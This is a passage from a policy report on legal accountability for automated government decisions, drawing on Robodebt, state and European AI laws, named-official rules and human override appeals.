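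A Canadian whose application fails can ask the Federal Court to review the decision on ordinary grounds, such as unfair procedure. The directive doesn't add a right to sue. If a department ignores it, the Treasury Board has to respond. The board can amend or withdraw the directive without a vote in Parliament.

The directive has lasted longer than either of OMB's AI memoranda, but it hasn't faced the same test, a change of the party in power. The Liberals were in office when the Treasury Board issued it and won the elections of 2019, 2021 and 2025, so nobody knows whether another party would keep it.

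### State laws in New York, Kentucky, Montana and Texas

Several American states have passed statutes on their own agencies' use of AI. New York's LOADinG Act looked like one of the strongest when legislators passed it in 2024. It would have required regular impact assessments and barred state agencies from automating decisions on matters such as public benefits without continuing human review. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing amendments with legislators, and in early 2025 the amendments replaced most of these duties. The law now mainly requires an inventory of state AI systems and the disclosure of software used in employment decisions, and it protects state employees from displacement by AI. It gives residents who lose a benefit no new right of appeal.

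Kentucky's Senate Bill 4, from 2025, makes a state committee responsible for AI standards. Agencies must disclose when they use AI to make a decision about a person or business, and when AI produces material that informs one. The duty therefore covers decision support, which the Finnish law largely leaves out. When a system makes decisions about residents, the agency must also explain how much humans review its decisions and how to appeal them.

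Montana's House Bill 178, also from 2025, is closer to the proposed override appeal. It requires a person in a responsible position to review any AI recommendation or decision that could affect someone's rights, duties or privileges. The review happens whether or not anyone complains, which helps people who don't know that software was involved. But the law doesn't require the reviewer to gather new evidence, so a reviewer who saw only the wrong wage record could easily confirm the mistake.

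Neither the Kentucky nor the Montana law creates a separate right to sue. A resident would normally have to raise a breach in an ordinary appeal against the decision. That might work well in Montana if the agency had no record of a human review.

Texas passed two relevant laws in 2025. One directs the state's technology department to write an ethics code and minimum standards for systems that make important decisions or are a "controlling factor" in them. Agencies could argue over that phrase, as federal agencies do over "principal basis". The other, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, bars government bodies from social scoring and some uses of biometric identification, and requires agencies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. It expressly rules out private lawsuits, and only the attorney general can enforce it. Texans can report violations, but they depend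 on the attorney general, an elected state official, to act against state agencies.

Michigan's ban on fraud findings based solely on a computer mismatch is narrower but easier for a claimant to use. A claimant accused of fraud can cite it in an appeal, and the agency has to show what other evidence it had.

### What a new memorandum could fix

OMB could adopt many of the Finnish and Canadian rules in its next memorandum. The memorandum could cover fixed-rule software and decision support, set graded duties, require agencies to publish a deployment decision for each system, and restore notice to the people affected. OMB could also reject any removal of a high-impact label without a published reason, which would have exposed the unexplained changes at Homeland Security. An administration that wanted these rules could put them in place long before Congress passed a bill.

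A later president could withdraw rules set by a memorandum, and a memorandum wouldn't give the person affected a claim in court. It also binds only federal agencies, but state agencies ran the software in Arkansas and Michigan. Congress often attaches conditions to the money it gives states, and it could use them to require human appeals and named officials in programmes such as Medicaid. Without such a condition, a federal statute with all four duties would not have helped Tammy Dobbs in Arkansas.

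## Does naming an official make anyone answerable?

If Congress required it, the letter that stopped the woman's payment would carry an official's name. She would know whom to write to, but the official might have no power over the fraud model and face no consequences if the model was wrong. Legislatures have tied officials to decisions in several ways. Some laws treat a computer's output as the decision of a minister or department head. Others put a named employee in charge of each case, make an official repay money the government should not have paid, or require someone to sign a statement that the result is right.

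### Deeming clauses

Australian social security law has had a deeming clause since 2001. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the head's own. Section 495A of the Migration Act 1958 does the same for the immigration minister. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) counts 46 pieces of legislation that authorise automated decisions. Some do little more than give that authority, while recent ones usually add safeguards.

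Britain's Social Security Act 1998 goes slightly further. It allows decisions by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible", but doesn't require the department to tell claimants who that officer is.

Agencies want these clauses because a court may otherwise find that nobody made a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Australian tax office sent a man a computer-generated letter that appeared to accept $839,115 as full payment of his debt, including interest. He paid, and the office then said the letter was a mistake and asked for more interest. Two of the three judges sided with the office. They reasoned that an official had typed details into a template, but nobody had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest, so the man had no decision to rely on.

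A deeming clause prevents that result by giving the decision a legal author. The idea is old. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), an English court accepted that a civil servant could requisition a factory in a minister's name, since no minister could attend to every such case. But that civil servant had at least considered whether the government needed the factory. Under a deeming clause, the minister's name stays on the decision even when no civil servant has considered anything. The claimant has a decision to appeal against and a defendant to sue, but there is no official who noticed that her wages looked odd or who can explain their reasoning.

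A human signature can be just as meaningless. The Attorney-General's Department describes one form of automation in which a computer recommends a decision and an official signs it after little or no analysis.

Since March 2026, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which advises departments on drafting bills, has said that a law authorising automated decisions must name, by position or title, a natural person with ultimate responsibility. This is usually the minister or the agency head, but the note also allows the agency itself if it is a separate legal entity, even though an agency isn't a natural person. Drafters choose the nominee according to who holds the power under the Act, which may have little to do with who understands the software.

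The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a dispute over fees at the Kansas City stockyards. It held that "the one who decides must hear", so the official setting the fees had to consider the evidence, although staff could sift it first. When the dispute returned in 1941, the Court said judges should not normally question an official about how he had reached his decision. A federal deeming clause would therefore give the woman a decision-maker, but she could rarely find out whether that person knew about her case.

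### Italy's official for each procedure

Since 1990, Italy's Law 241 has required the head of each office to assign every case to an employee, called the *responsabile del procedimento*. If the head assigns nobody, the head is responsible. The notice that opens a case gives the employee's name.

This employee checks the facts, asks for missing documents, lets people correct mistakes and can order inspections. A more senior official often takes the final decision, but must give reasons for departing from the employee's findings. If the Italian rule applied to the woman in the invented case, she could ring someone whose job included finding out whose wages they were.

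The employee's duties are less clear when software handles the whole case. After a school reform in 2015, Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts around the country. Some complained that it had sent them far from home while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they wanted. In 2019 judgments, the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted that agencies could automate such decisions, but it found for the teachers because they couldn't learn how the algorithm had produced the results. The court also held that the authority with the legal power to decide must be able to check the algorithm's logic and must answer for the outcome. This shifts responsibility from individual files, which Law 241 was written for, to the system.

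### Officials who repay mistakes

Some American officials are already personally liable for payments they approve. Before the Treasury makes a federal payment, a certifying officer vouches for the facts, the arithmetic and the legal basis. If the payment is illegal or incorrect, the officer owes the government the amount. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, can excuse an officer who relied on official records and couldn't have discovered the mistake with reasonable diligence. An officer in doubt can ask for a ruling before certifying the payment.

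Congress created this liability in 1941, when an officer could still look through the vouchers. By 1977, computers were producing payments far faster than anyone could check them, and GAO's *New Methods Needed for Checking Payments Made by Computers* recommended giving certifying officers evidence that the system worked, through reviews at least once a year and checks after major changes. Agencies may also examine a statistical sample of smaller vouchers, and an officer who acts in good faith is not liable for payments outside the sample. Federal payment law thus already lets one person answer for a computer system without reading every case.

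However, a certifying officer may have to repay a benefit that went to an ineligible person, but owes nothing when a payment wrongly stops. Applying the same rule to the fraud model would give the model's owner a reason to stop more payments. The woman would need an official who was equally answerable for both kinds of mistake, and few people would take a job that could bankrupt them because of a badly set threshold. Discipline, loss of a bonus or removal from the post would be more realistic penalties.

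### Signed statements

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, requires chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to sign their firms' financial reports. They must also certify that they have set up and tested internal controls. Knowingly certifying false accounts is a crime. Nobody expects the chief executive to have checked each invoice, so the signature covers the system that produced the figures.

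Since 1998, US tax law has generally required an Internal Revenue Service employee who proposes a penalty to get a supervisor's written approval for it, but Congress made a large exception for penalties "automatically calculated through electronic means". In *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), the Tax Court applied the exception to a couple whose penalty came from a computer program without any examiner's involvement. A supervisor would have had to approve the same penalty if an employee had worked it out by hand, so the couple had less protection because nobody had looked at their case.

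### How Robodebt worked

Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits, is the best test of what a deeming clause achieves when a system goes badly wrong. The scheme compared the earnings people had reported to the welfare agency with those employers had reported to the tax office. A pilot began in 2015, and the government stopped using the central method in November 2019. Staff had compared these records before the pilot, but they had investigated the differences themselves.

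Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax records often covered a whole year. Robodebt divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

In a simplified example, a student receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year and earns nothing. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns $1,600 a fortnight for the other 13, a total of $20,800. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. She owes nothing, because she had no earnings while she was claiming. But averaging spreads her earnings over all 26 fortnights, which gives her $800 in each. That income would have reduced her benefit by $350 a fortnight, so the system calculates an overpayment of 13 × $350, or $4,550.

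The answer would have been right for somebody who really earned $800 every fortnight. Carney (2026) points out in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the government already held data showing that many claimants' earnings varied. Michigan's MiDAS had made the same kind of mistake over three-month periods.

Robodebt also shifted the burden of proof to the people said to owe money, some of whom had to look for payslips that were years old. The automated scheme raised 20,000 debts a week, about as many as staff had previously raised in a year. Carney puts the total at 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off $1.751 billion. A later settlement, with a further $475 million in compensation, took the cost to $2.4 billion, and the Federal Court approved it in June 2026.

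Only about one debt in 2,000 reached the outside tribunal that could have corrected it. Tribunal members ruled against the scheme in around 210 cases, and the government appealed none of those decisions. The tribunal's first level sat in private and didn't publish its reasons, whereas an appeal would have led to a public hearing and perhaps a ruling that applied to everyone. A Federal Court case, *Amato v Commonwealth* (2019), finally defeated the scheme.

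In July 2023, a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, but ministers approved the scheme based on a submission that left out the problem.

The commission made two recommendations about automation. It asked the government to consider one legal framework for automated services (recommendation 17.1), with a clear route to review, a plain explanation of each system on the department's website, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that outside experts could examine them. It also asked the government to consider a body that could monitor and audit automated decisions (recommendation 17.2). It did not ask for a named official in either recommendation. The law formally had one already, since section 6A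 had made the head of the department the author of computer decisions 14 years before the pilot began.

### What happened to the officials

In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees standards in the civil service, reported that 12 current and former officials had breached its code of conduct a total of 97 times. They included two former department heads, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon. Four officials still in the civil service received penalties such as reprimands, fines and demotions. None of the four lost their job, and the commission had no power to punish those who had left.

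The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In June 2024 the anti-corruption commission decided not to investigate them, because it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and couldn't impose a sanction, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*. The commission reversed this decision after its inspector criticised how its head had handled a conflict of interest. The investigation began in April 2025 and its findings came out in March 2026.

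The six were five officials and Scott Morrison, the minister for social services when the scheme began and later prime minister, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that the commission found serious corrupt conduct by two of the officials. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled colleagues in another department while they prepared the submission to ministers in 2015, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four. It attributed Morrison's failure to realise that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*.

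The commission didn't refer either official to prosecutors. Their most important admissions came out during its investigation and weren't admissible in a criminal trial, and the remaining evidence wasn't strong enough.

Withnell was general manager of business integrity at the Department of Human Services from 2008 to 2017, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout*, so he was not a junior employee taking the blame for somebody else. But the corruption findings against him and Wilson were for misleading people about the scheme, and would have been much the same if the scheme had produced few wrong debts. More than a decade after the pilot, investigators had established who concealed the legal problem. No official had a legal duty to answer for how many of the debts were false, and taxpayers paid the compensation.

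### Reform in Australia up to late 2026

Parliament has fixed much of the system for handling complaints. A new Administrative Review Tribunal opened in October 2024, and its president must report systemic problems to ministers and agencies. The tribunal can publish important rulings with the names removed, which makes it harder for a department to hide the cases it loses. Since 2025, department heads and their staff have also had a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman, which Wilson's conduct in 2017 showed was needed.

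Progress on automation itself has been slower. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework until January 2025. iTnews reports that in July 2026 the government asked the Attorney-General to develop one. From 10 December 2026, amendments to the Privacy Act will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when programs use personal information to make important decisions. Carney thinks these disclosures may reveal that a system exists but not how it works.

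Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require agencies to be open about where they use automation, human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and a right to fast review. As of 5 November, the government had given no date for its own draft and the House of Representatives was still considering Chaney's, according to *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report from Tin Tức TTXVN.

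Meanwhile, a 2026 government bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support, included provisions to let the chief executive of the scheme's agency automate a broad range of decisions, according to the Human Technology Institute (2026). The University of Technology Sydney (2026) objected that the bill as introduced covered decisions requiring discretion, such as how much support a person needs, and left the safeguards to guidance that the bill didn't spell out. The government agreed to an amendment requiring the chief executive to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Parliament has since passed the bill.

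The chief executive is an identifiable person with power over the system, so this law comes closer to naming an official than section 6A did in practice. But a week's notice gives outsiders very little time to test anything, and publishing details doesn't oblige the chief executive to measure how often the system is wrong.

### Experiments on accountability

Supporters expect officials to look harder for mistakes if they have to answer for them. Psychologists have tested a version of this idea, mostly in research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

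In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do simulated flight tasks with a computer aid that sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes gave wrong instructions. The researchers told some students they would have to justify their performance, and varied which part. Students accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions than students who were not accountable. A specific duty to get the answer right may therefore prevent more errors than a general warning that somebody is watching.

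Professionals were harder to influence. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator and told some that they would have to explain how they had used the automation. This made no measurable difference. When the system gave a false warning of an engine fire, the pilots shut the engine down even though other instruments showed it running normally. However, pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer mistakes. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to work carefully, so this doesn't prove that a law could produce the same feeling.

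Lerner and Tetlock's review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) helps explain the mixed results. People think more carefully when they know in advance that they will have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose opinion they can't guess. If they know what the audience wants, they tend to supply it, and if they have already committed to a decision, they look for reasons they were right. The officials behind Robodebt knew that ministers wanted savings, and by 2017 they had a scheme to defend, so making them more answerable to those ministers would probably not have helped.

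An official can answer for following the right steps or for getting good results. *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared the two in a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their method, and the gap grew over time. Those who answered for their method were better at sharing knowledge that helped others. A named official should probably answer for both, because one who answered only for procedure could run a well-documented system that was usually wrong.

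There is less support for relying on the signature itself. A well-known 2012 paper reported that people were more honest on a form if they signed it at the top instead of the bottom. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), who included the original researchers, repeated the work with more people and found no such effect. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021 because of fabricated data. Although these studies tested where people sign rather than whether they should, they are a reason to care more about what the official must check before signing than about the form.

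All the participants in these experiments did the task themselves. Nobody appears to have tested whether holding a senior official answerable for a system makes its decisions more accurate, so the case for doing that rests on an analogy with these experiments.

### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses to protect the rest. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she describes accidents in aviation and nuclear power in which the public blamed operators who had little control over the machines. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in experiments that asked people about imaginary crashes in cars that a human and a computer drove together. When both had made a mistake, participants blamed the human more.

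The workload makes this objection stronger. Suppose a named official is responsible for 200,000 decisions a year and works 220 days of seven and a half hours, or 1,650 hours. That allows about 30 seconds for each decision, with no time left for meetings, email or fixing anything. At Robodebt's rate of 20,000 debts a week, the official would have less than seven seconds for each.

An official can't read a file, ring an employer and consider the answer in 30 seconds. An official who had to take responsibility for each result would end up signing them in bulk, as the Attorney-General's Department describes, and would then be blamed for mistakes they had no chance of finding. Finland's lawmakers had a related concern when they rejected a plan to make only a service's manager liable for its automated decisions.

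The best reply is to make the official answerable for the system's design and error rate instead of for each decision. The design includes the rules, the data, the score at which a payment stops and the instructions to staff, all of which a person can understand and change. An official answerable for Robodebt's design would have needed to ask only once whether it made sense to divide annual income by 26.

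An official can also measure the error rate without reading every decision. Suppose staff pick 400 of the 200,000 decisions at random, investigate them properly and find that 40 are wrong. The true error rate is then probably between 7 and 13 per cent, so between 14,000 and 26,000 people a year get the wrong result. If each investigation takes an hour, the work would take one employee about three months. A far smaller sample would have exposed MiDAS, because 85 per cent of its automated findings were wrong, and a sample of just 20 would typically have included 17 wrong ones.

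The sample has to be random. The appeal figures required by the model clause on expiry dates would have made Robodebt look fairly harmless, because so few debts reached the tribunal. An average can also hide a group that the system treats badly. If a program is wrong for 1 per cent of people with steady wages and 60 per cent of people with irregular ones, and one person in ten has irregular wages, its overall error rate is 6.9 per cent. The official should therefore have to report the rates for different groups. Somebody outside the official's team should draw the sample, because people with an interest in a system's survival can mislead others about it, as the cases of Withnell and Wilson show.

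This answers the scapegoat objection only if the official's powers match the duty. The model clause already gives the official the power to stop the system, but he or she would also need a budget for testing and access to the vendor's code, or at least the right to run trial cases. An official who inherits a system also needs time to inspect it. Congress could give a new appointee 90 days to accept the system in writing or demand changes, and hold the appointee responsible for its design only after that. The agency head should remain answerable for refusing the money or the changes, since otherwise the named official could take the blame for the head's decision.

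Even when a named official owns the system, nobody has considered the wages of the woman in the invented case. The official can learn that 10 per cent of payment stops are wrong without knowing that hers is one of them. The woman would need somebody like the Italian employee, or a reviewer on appeal, to look at her file.

### Appointing and dismissing the official

In the United States, the Constitution's Appointments Clause limits who can hold this much power. It covers "officers", people in continuing posts who exercise significant federal authority. The President nominates principal officers, who are the most senior, and the Senate confirms them. Congress can let the President, a court or the head of a department appoint inferior officers, who work under a more senior official. An official who could switch off a national payment system might well count as an officer, whatever the statute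 called the post.

*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) shows how this could affect the four duties. The Secretary of Commerce had appointed more than 200 administrative patent judges, who could cancel patents, and no Senate-confirmed official could review their decisions. The Supreme Court held that inferior officers could not make the executive branch's final decisions in this way. It left the judges in their posts but allowed the director of the Patent Office, whom the Senate confirms, to review their decisions.

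Congress could therefore let an agency head choose the named official, as long as the head or another Senate-confirmed superior could review what the official did. The same problem arises for the person who hears an override appeal, if that person's decision is final within the agency. The superior needs the power to review cases but doesn't have to use it in each one. That power would, however, let a political appointee restart a system the named official had stopped. A statute could at least require the appointee to do so in writing, with reasons, and to send a copy to Congress.

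Protecting the official from dismissal would be difficult. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress could not stop the President from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 decision that had allowed such limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the President can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. In a separate case on the same day, the Court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of the bank's distinct history.

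The Court did not decide what happens to inferior officers. Older cases allow Congress to restrict a department head's power to remove some of them, but it is now unclear whether those cases survive or whether the President could dismiss such officers directly. A statute that relied on protecting the named official from dismissal would probably be challenged in court. This outcome suits conservatives who want bureaucrats to be easier to dismiss, but not Whitehead and Whitehead, who want officials who can refuse.

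Congress has more freedom over procedure. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedural rules for agencies, and it suggests quorum requirements, which stop a commission from acting when too few members are in office. The model clause on named officials includes a 30-day limit on vacancies that would work similarly. A President could still dismiss an official who had reported a high error rate, but the agency would then have 30 days to find someone else willing to take responsibility for the system. To stop the agency from filling the post with a compliant stand-in, Congress could require every new official, even a temporary one, to publish the latest error rates before the system continued to run.

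## Can a human reviewer overrule the system?

Suppose the woman in the invented case appeals, and an employee runs her details through the fraud model again. The wages in the database haven't changed, so the score is the same and the payment stays stopped. A rerun would catch little besides a transmission error.

A more careful employee might check that the system worked as designed by confirming that the wage file arrived intact, that the agency was using the right version of the model and that the software applied the correct threshold. Her case would pass every check even though the wages belonged to somebody else, because the software processed them as designed.

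An employee deciding the case afresh would check whether the claimant earned the wages. He would read her payslips, call the employer and, if the wages belonged to someone else, restore her payment regardless of the system's score. A review is an override appeal only if it allows the employee to do all this.

Rerunning the model still has some use as evidence. In *Challenging the Machine*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) recommend that a government system always produce the same output from the same inputs, and that agencies keep records of every version. If the model scored the woman 93 in May and 61 in June on identical data, her lawyer could ask the agency to explain the difference.

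### What a fresh decision needs

The reviewer has to see the data and the reasons behind the result. Landau and colleagues list several ways a decision can go wrong. Developers may train a model on biased data, a program may misstate the law, a record about the person may be false, or an official may misread the output. A probabilistic model will also make some mistakes even when it works as designed. A reviewer who sees only a score can't tell which of these problems affected it. If the reviewer can see that the score depends on wages from an employer 500 miles away, they can check whether that wage record is correct.

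The reviewer also needs the power to take new evidence. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, an article by the same team, gives the example of a benefit that depends on "medical necessity". The software uses a fixed list of factors, but the law doesn't limit a claimant to that list, so she must be able to show necessity in other ways. In Arkansas, an appeal confined to the nurse's questionnaire would have missed anything the questionnaire didn't cover.

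The reviewer must be able to replace the system's decision with his own. If he can only recommend a change, the unit that runs the software makes the final decision about its own mistakes. After *Arthrex*, a Senate-confirmed official would probably need the power to review his decisions. The reviewer also needs enough time to call an employer and wait for a reply, and a manager with no savings target that depends on payments staying stopped.

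The last requirement is to suspend the original decision during the appeal, because somebody who lives on a monthly payment can lose her home before she wins. American law already requires this in some cases. A recipient of Supplemental Security Income who appeals within ten days of getting the notice generally keeps the payment until the agency decides the first appeal, although the agency may ask for the money back if she loses. Disability insurance has a similar rule for people whose benefits stop because their health has improved, but that rule wouldn't cover a dispute about wages.

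Social Security claimants can already get most of the rest. An administrative law judge, who works for the agency but has some independence from it, hears the case afresh, accepts new evidence and can replace the earlier decision. Claimants usually have to ask for a paper reconsideration first and may then wait many months for the hearing, so an override appeal would mainly let them use an existing right sooner. It would change much more for people refused a visa at an American consulate, who have no formal appeal and can rarely get a court to intervene.

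### France's condition for appeals

French law prohibited fully automated administrative decisions until a 2018 statute allowed them. Members of parliament who opposed the statute argued that agencies would be giving up their duty to judge individual cases. The Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes, upheld it in June 2018, partly because anybody subject to such a decision could appeal to the agency, which would then have to decide without relying exclusively on the algorithm ("sans pouvoir se fonder exclusivement sur l'algorithme").

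That wording rules out a review that only reruns the algorithm. It probably also rules out one that only checks whether the system worked as designed, since the result would still rest on the algorithm's output alone. But it leaves that output in the file and doesn't specify what else the reviewer must consider, how long he should spend or whether he must accept new evidence. He could rely almost entirely on the score and still claim to have considered something else.

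The Council also relied on other conditions. Agencies may not base a fully automated decision on sensitive data such as health records. They must be able to explain to the person in detail how the software handled the case, so they can't rely solely on an algorithm that rewrites its own rules without their control. The decision must also disclose that an algorithm made it, because otherwise few people would think to ask for a human. Since July 2020, a claimant has been able to have a fully automated decision annulled if that notice is missing, as Maximilien Lanna explains in the French part of *Case 1* (2026), a comparative study of appeals against software.

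A reviewer needs the authority to change the result and the competence to judge it. *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024), a report by France's ombudsman, the Defender of Rights, adds two conditions from the legal scholar Winston Maxwell. The reviewer must know the algorithm's limits and must consider whether the case differs from those it was designed for.

Affelnet, the system that allocates pupils to upper secondary schools, failed to meet these conditions in at least one case. In 2021 it rejected all of one girl's choices. Her parents knew she had good grades and asked to see the data, which showed a score of 0.000 for her schoolwork. A committee was supposed to assist the regional director with these decisions, but the education authority could not produce evidence that the committee had looked at her case. The authority corrected the mistake after the parents found it.

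The Defender received only one such complaint but suspects the problem is much wider. Few parents would know to ask for the figures, and a score of, say, 11 instead of 14 would look normal. The girl's case suggests that an appeal can work even where earlier oversight has failed, provided the family can see the inputs.

University admissions boards can have too little time to review each application. In 2018 one Paris university received 14,777 applications for its law degree, and the board had about a month to consider them. One person working full time would have had about 40 seconds for each application, and a board of ten would have had less than seven minutes. The board therefore inevitably relied heavily on the university's ranking algorithm.

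### Article 22 and its leading cases

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so European regulators have had to settle how much a human must contribute. Their guidelines say that somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision must be meaningfully involved. An Austrian court considered this in a 2025 case about the state employment service, which had built a tool to sort jobseekers by their chances of finding work. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils by the law firm Shoosmiths, lists what helped the service show that it wasn't relying solely on the software. The service had trained advisers to make their own assessments and discuss the results with jobseekers, who could ask for an independent review.

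Only fully automated decisions based on a contract or on consent carry a guaranteed right under Article 22 to human intervention, to put one's point of view and to contest the decision, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining automated decision-making*. Government decisions usually rely on a different exception, for automation authorised by law. Under that exception the legislature must provide its own "suitable measures", so the quality of the appeal depends heavily on the national statute.

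The EU's Court of Justice has made the article harder to avoid. In a 2023 case, a bank had refused an applicant a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that a score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By that reasoning, the second agency in the invented case made an automated decision when it scored the woman for fraud, even if a clerk at the paying agency later clicked "approve". The Defender of Rights thinks the ruling raises the same question about the risk scores that French family benefit offices use to choose whom to inspect.

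A 2025 judgment about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria helps people prepare a challenge to an automated decision. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Signposts From Luxembourg* (2026), the organisation must describe the procedure it actually applied clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used and how. If it considers the algorithm a trade secret, it must give the material to the regulator or court, which decides how much she can see. A similar rule would help American claimants who have been told that a benefit formula was secret.

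The Court of Justice went furthest in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about scanning phone and internet records for terrorist threats. It held that, because such software makes mistakes, a person must re-examine any positive result "by non-automated means" before the authorities take a measure that harms somebody. If the paying agency had to follow the same rule, an employee would check the wages while the woman was still receiving her money. It isn't clear that the court would extend the rule from surveillance to benefits.

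Enforcement has mostly concerned private companies. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that worked with the Dutch authority. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that software deactivated drivers' accounts without human review between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed. In a separate 2023 case, Amsterdam's court of appeal found that Uber had not shown that its staff played more than a symbolic part in deactivations.

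The Dutch regulator's draft guidance of March 2025 requires reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the system. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* similarly advises businesses to check that reviewers have enough information and can depart from the system's recommendation. These standards would suit an override appeal, but regulators can be slow. In the Uber case, the drivers' complaint reached CNIL in 2020, six years before the fine, and a fine does not compensate drivers for lost income.

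An ordinary appeal can be more useful to an individual than Article 22. *Case 1*, written by lawyers from several countries, considers a restaurant owner whose online application for a €5,000 bonus is blocked without explanation. In Austria, an administrative court would make its own findings of fact and decide whether she should have the money. In Germany, lawyers would first have to settle whether the words "You are not eligible" on a screen were a legal decision or just information, because she can appeal only against a decision. An American statute could avoid that dispute by stating that stopping or refusing a payment always counts as a decision.

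The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 that digital-rights campaigners thought would weaken it, but the member states' draft compromise dropped them, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The EU's AI Act will add a duty to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse the output. For systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, that duty now starts in December 2027. It should make overruling the software technically possible, but reviewers will still need the time and authority to do it.

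### Britain's new rules

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Erskine-Fox reports in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. Article 22 generally banned significant automated decisions, with some exceptions, while the new articles generally allow them with safeguards. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

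Shoosmiths explains that under the old rule, agencies had an incentive to involve an official before a decision, because this could keep a system outside Article 22. Now they can more easily let the software decide and bring in a human only if somebody objects. People therefore rely more on the appeal for protection, and those who don't object are less protected than before.

The new articles don't explicitly require the person who intervenes to decide afresh. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?*, draft guidance from the UK regulator, covers human intervention and contesting a decision under separate headings, but guidance is easier to change than the Act. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as "meaningful human involvement". They could use that power to decide whether a clerk merely clicking "approve" counts.

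Stricter rules remain for decisions that use health data and other sensitive information. In the invented case, the software stopped the woman's disability benefit because of wages, so the agency could argue that the decision used no health data. She might then have to rely on the weaker safeguards.

### Finnish Customs and refusals

Finnish Customs made about 3.76 million decisions in 2022, and software made 96 per cent of them. Most accept a declaration as submitted. If Customs intends to reject one, an official hears the customer and issues the decision. The main exceptions are requests to cancel an import declaration, which software can accept or reject, and declarations that lapse because the customer has done nothing. Customs doesn't automate penalties.

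Since January 2024, Customs has applied the same approach to appeals. Software may grant a request for review if the customer presents a new claim or new evidence, or if Customs' own risk assessment shows that the request is clearly justified. An official must issue any decision that refuses all or part of a request. Traficom, the transport agency, sends every request for review to an official.

The Customs rule reserves human reviewers' time for the people who need it, because somebody who has won doesn't need protection from the software. If an American agency adopted the rule, the woman could upload a letter from the employer and get her payment back the same day, as long as the letter matched a rule that officials had written in advance. If the software couldn't match the letter to a rule, a human would have to look at it.

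The drawback is that claimants could learn which documents trigger an automatic win, and some would forge them. Customs checks a sample of automated cases by hand, and a benefits agency would have to do the same. The rule also works less well when two people compete for the same thing, since giving a school place to one child may mean refusing it to another.

### How well people overrule software

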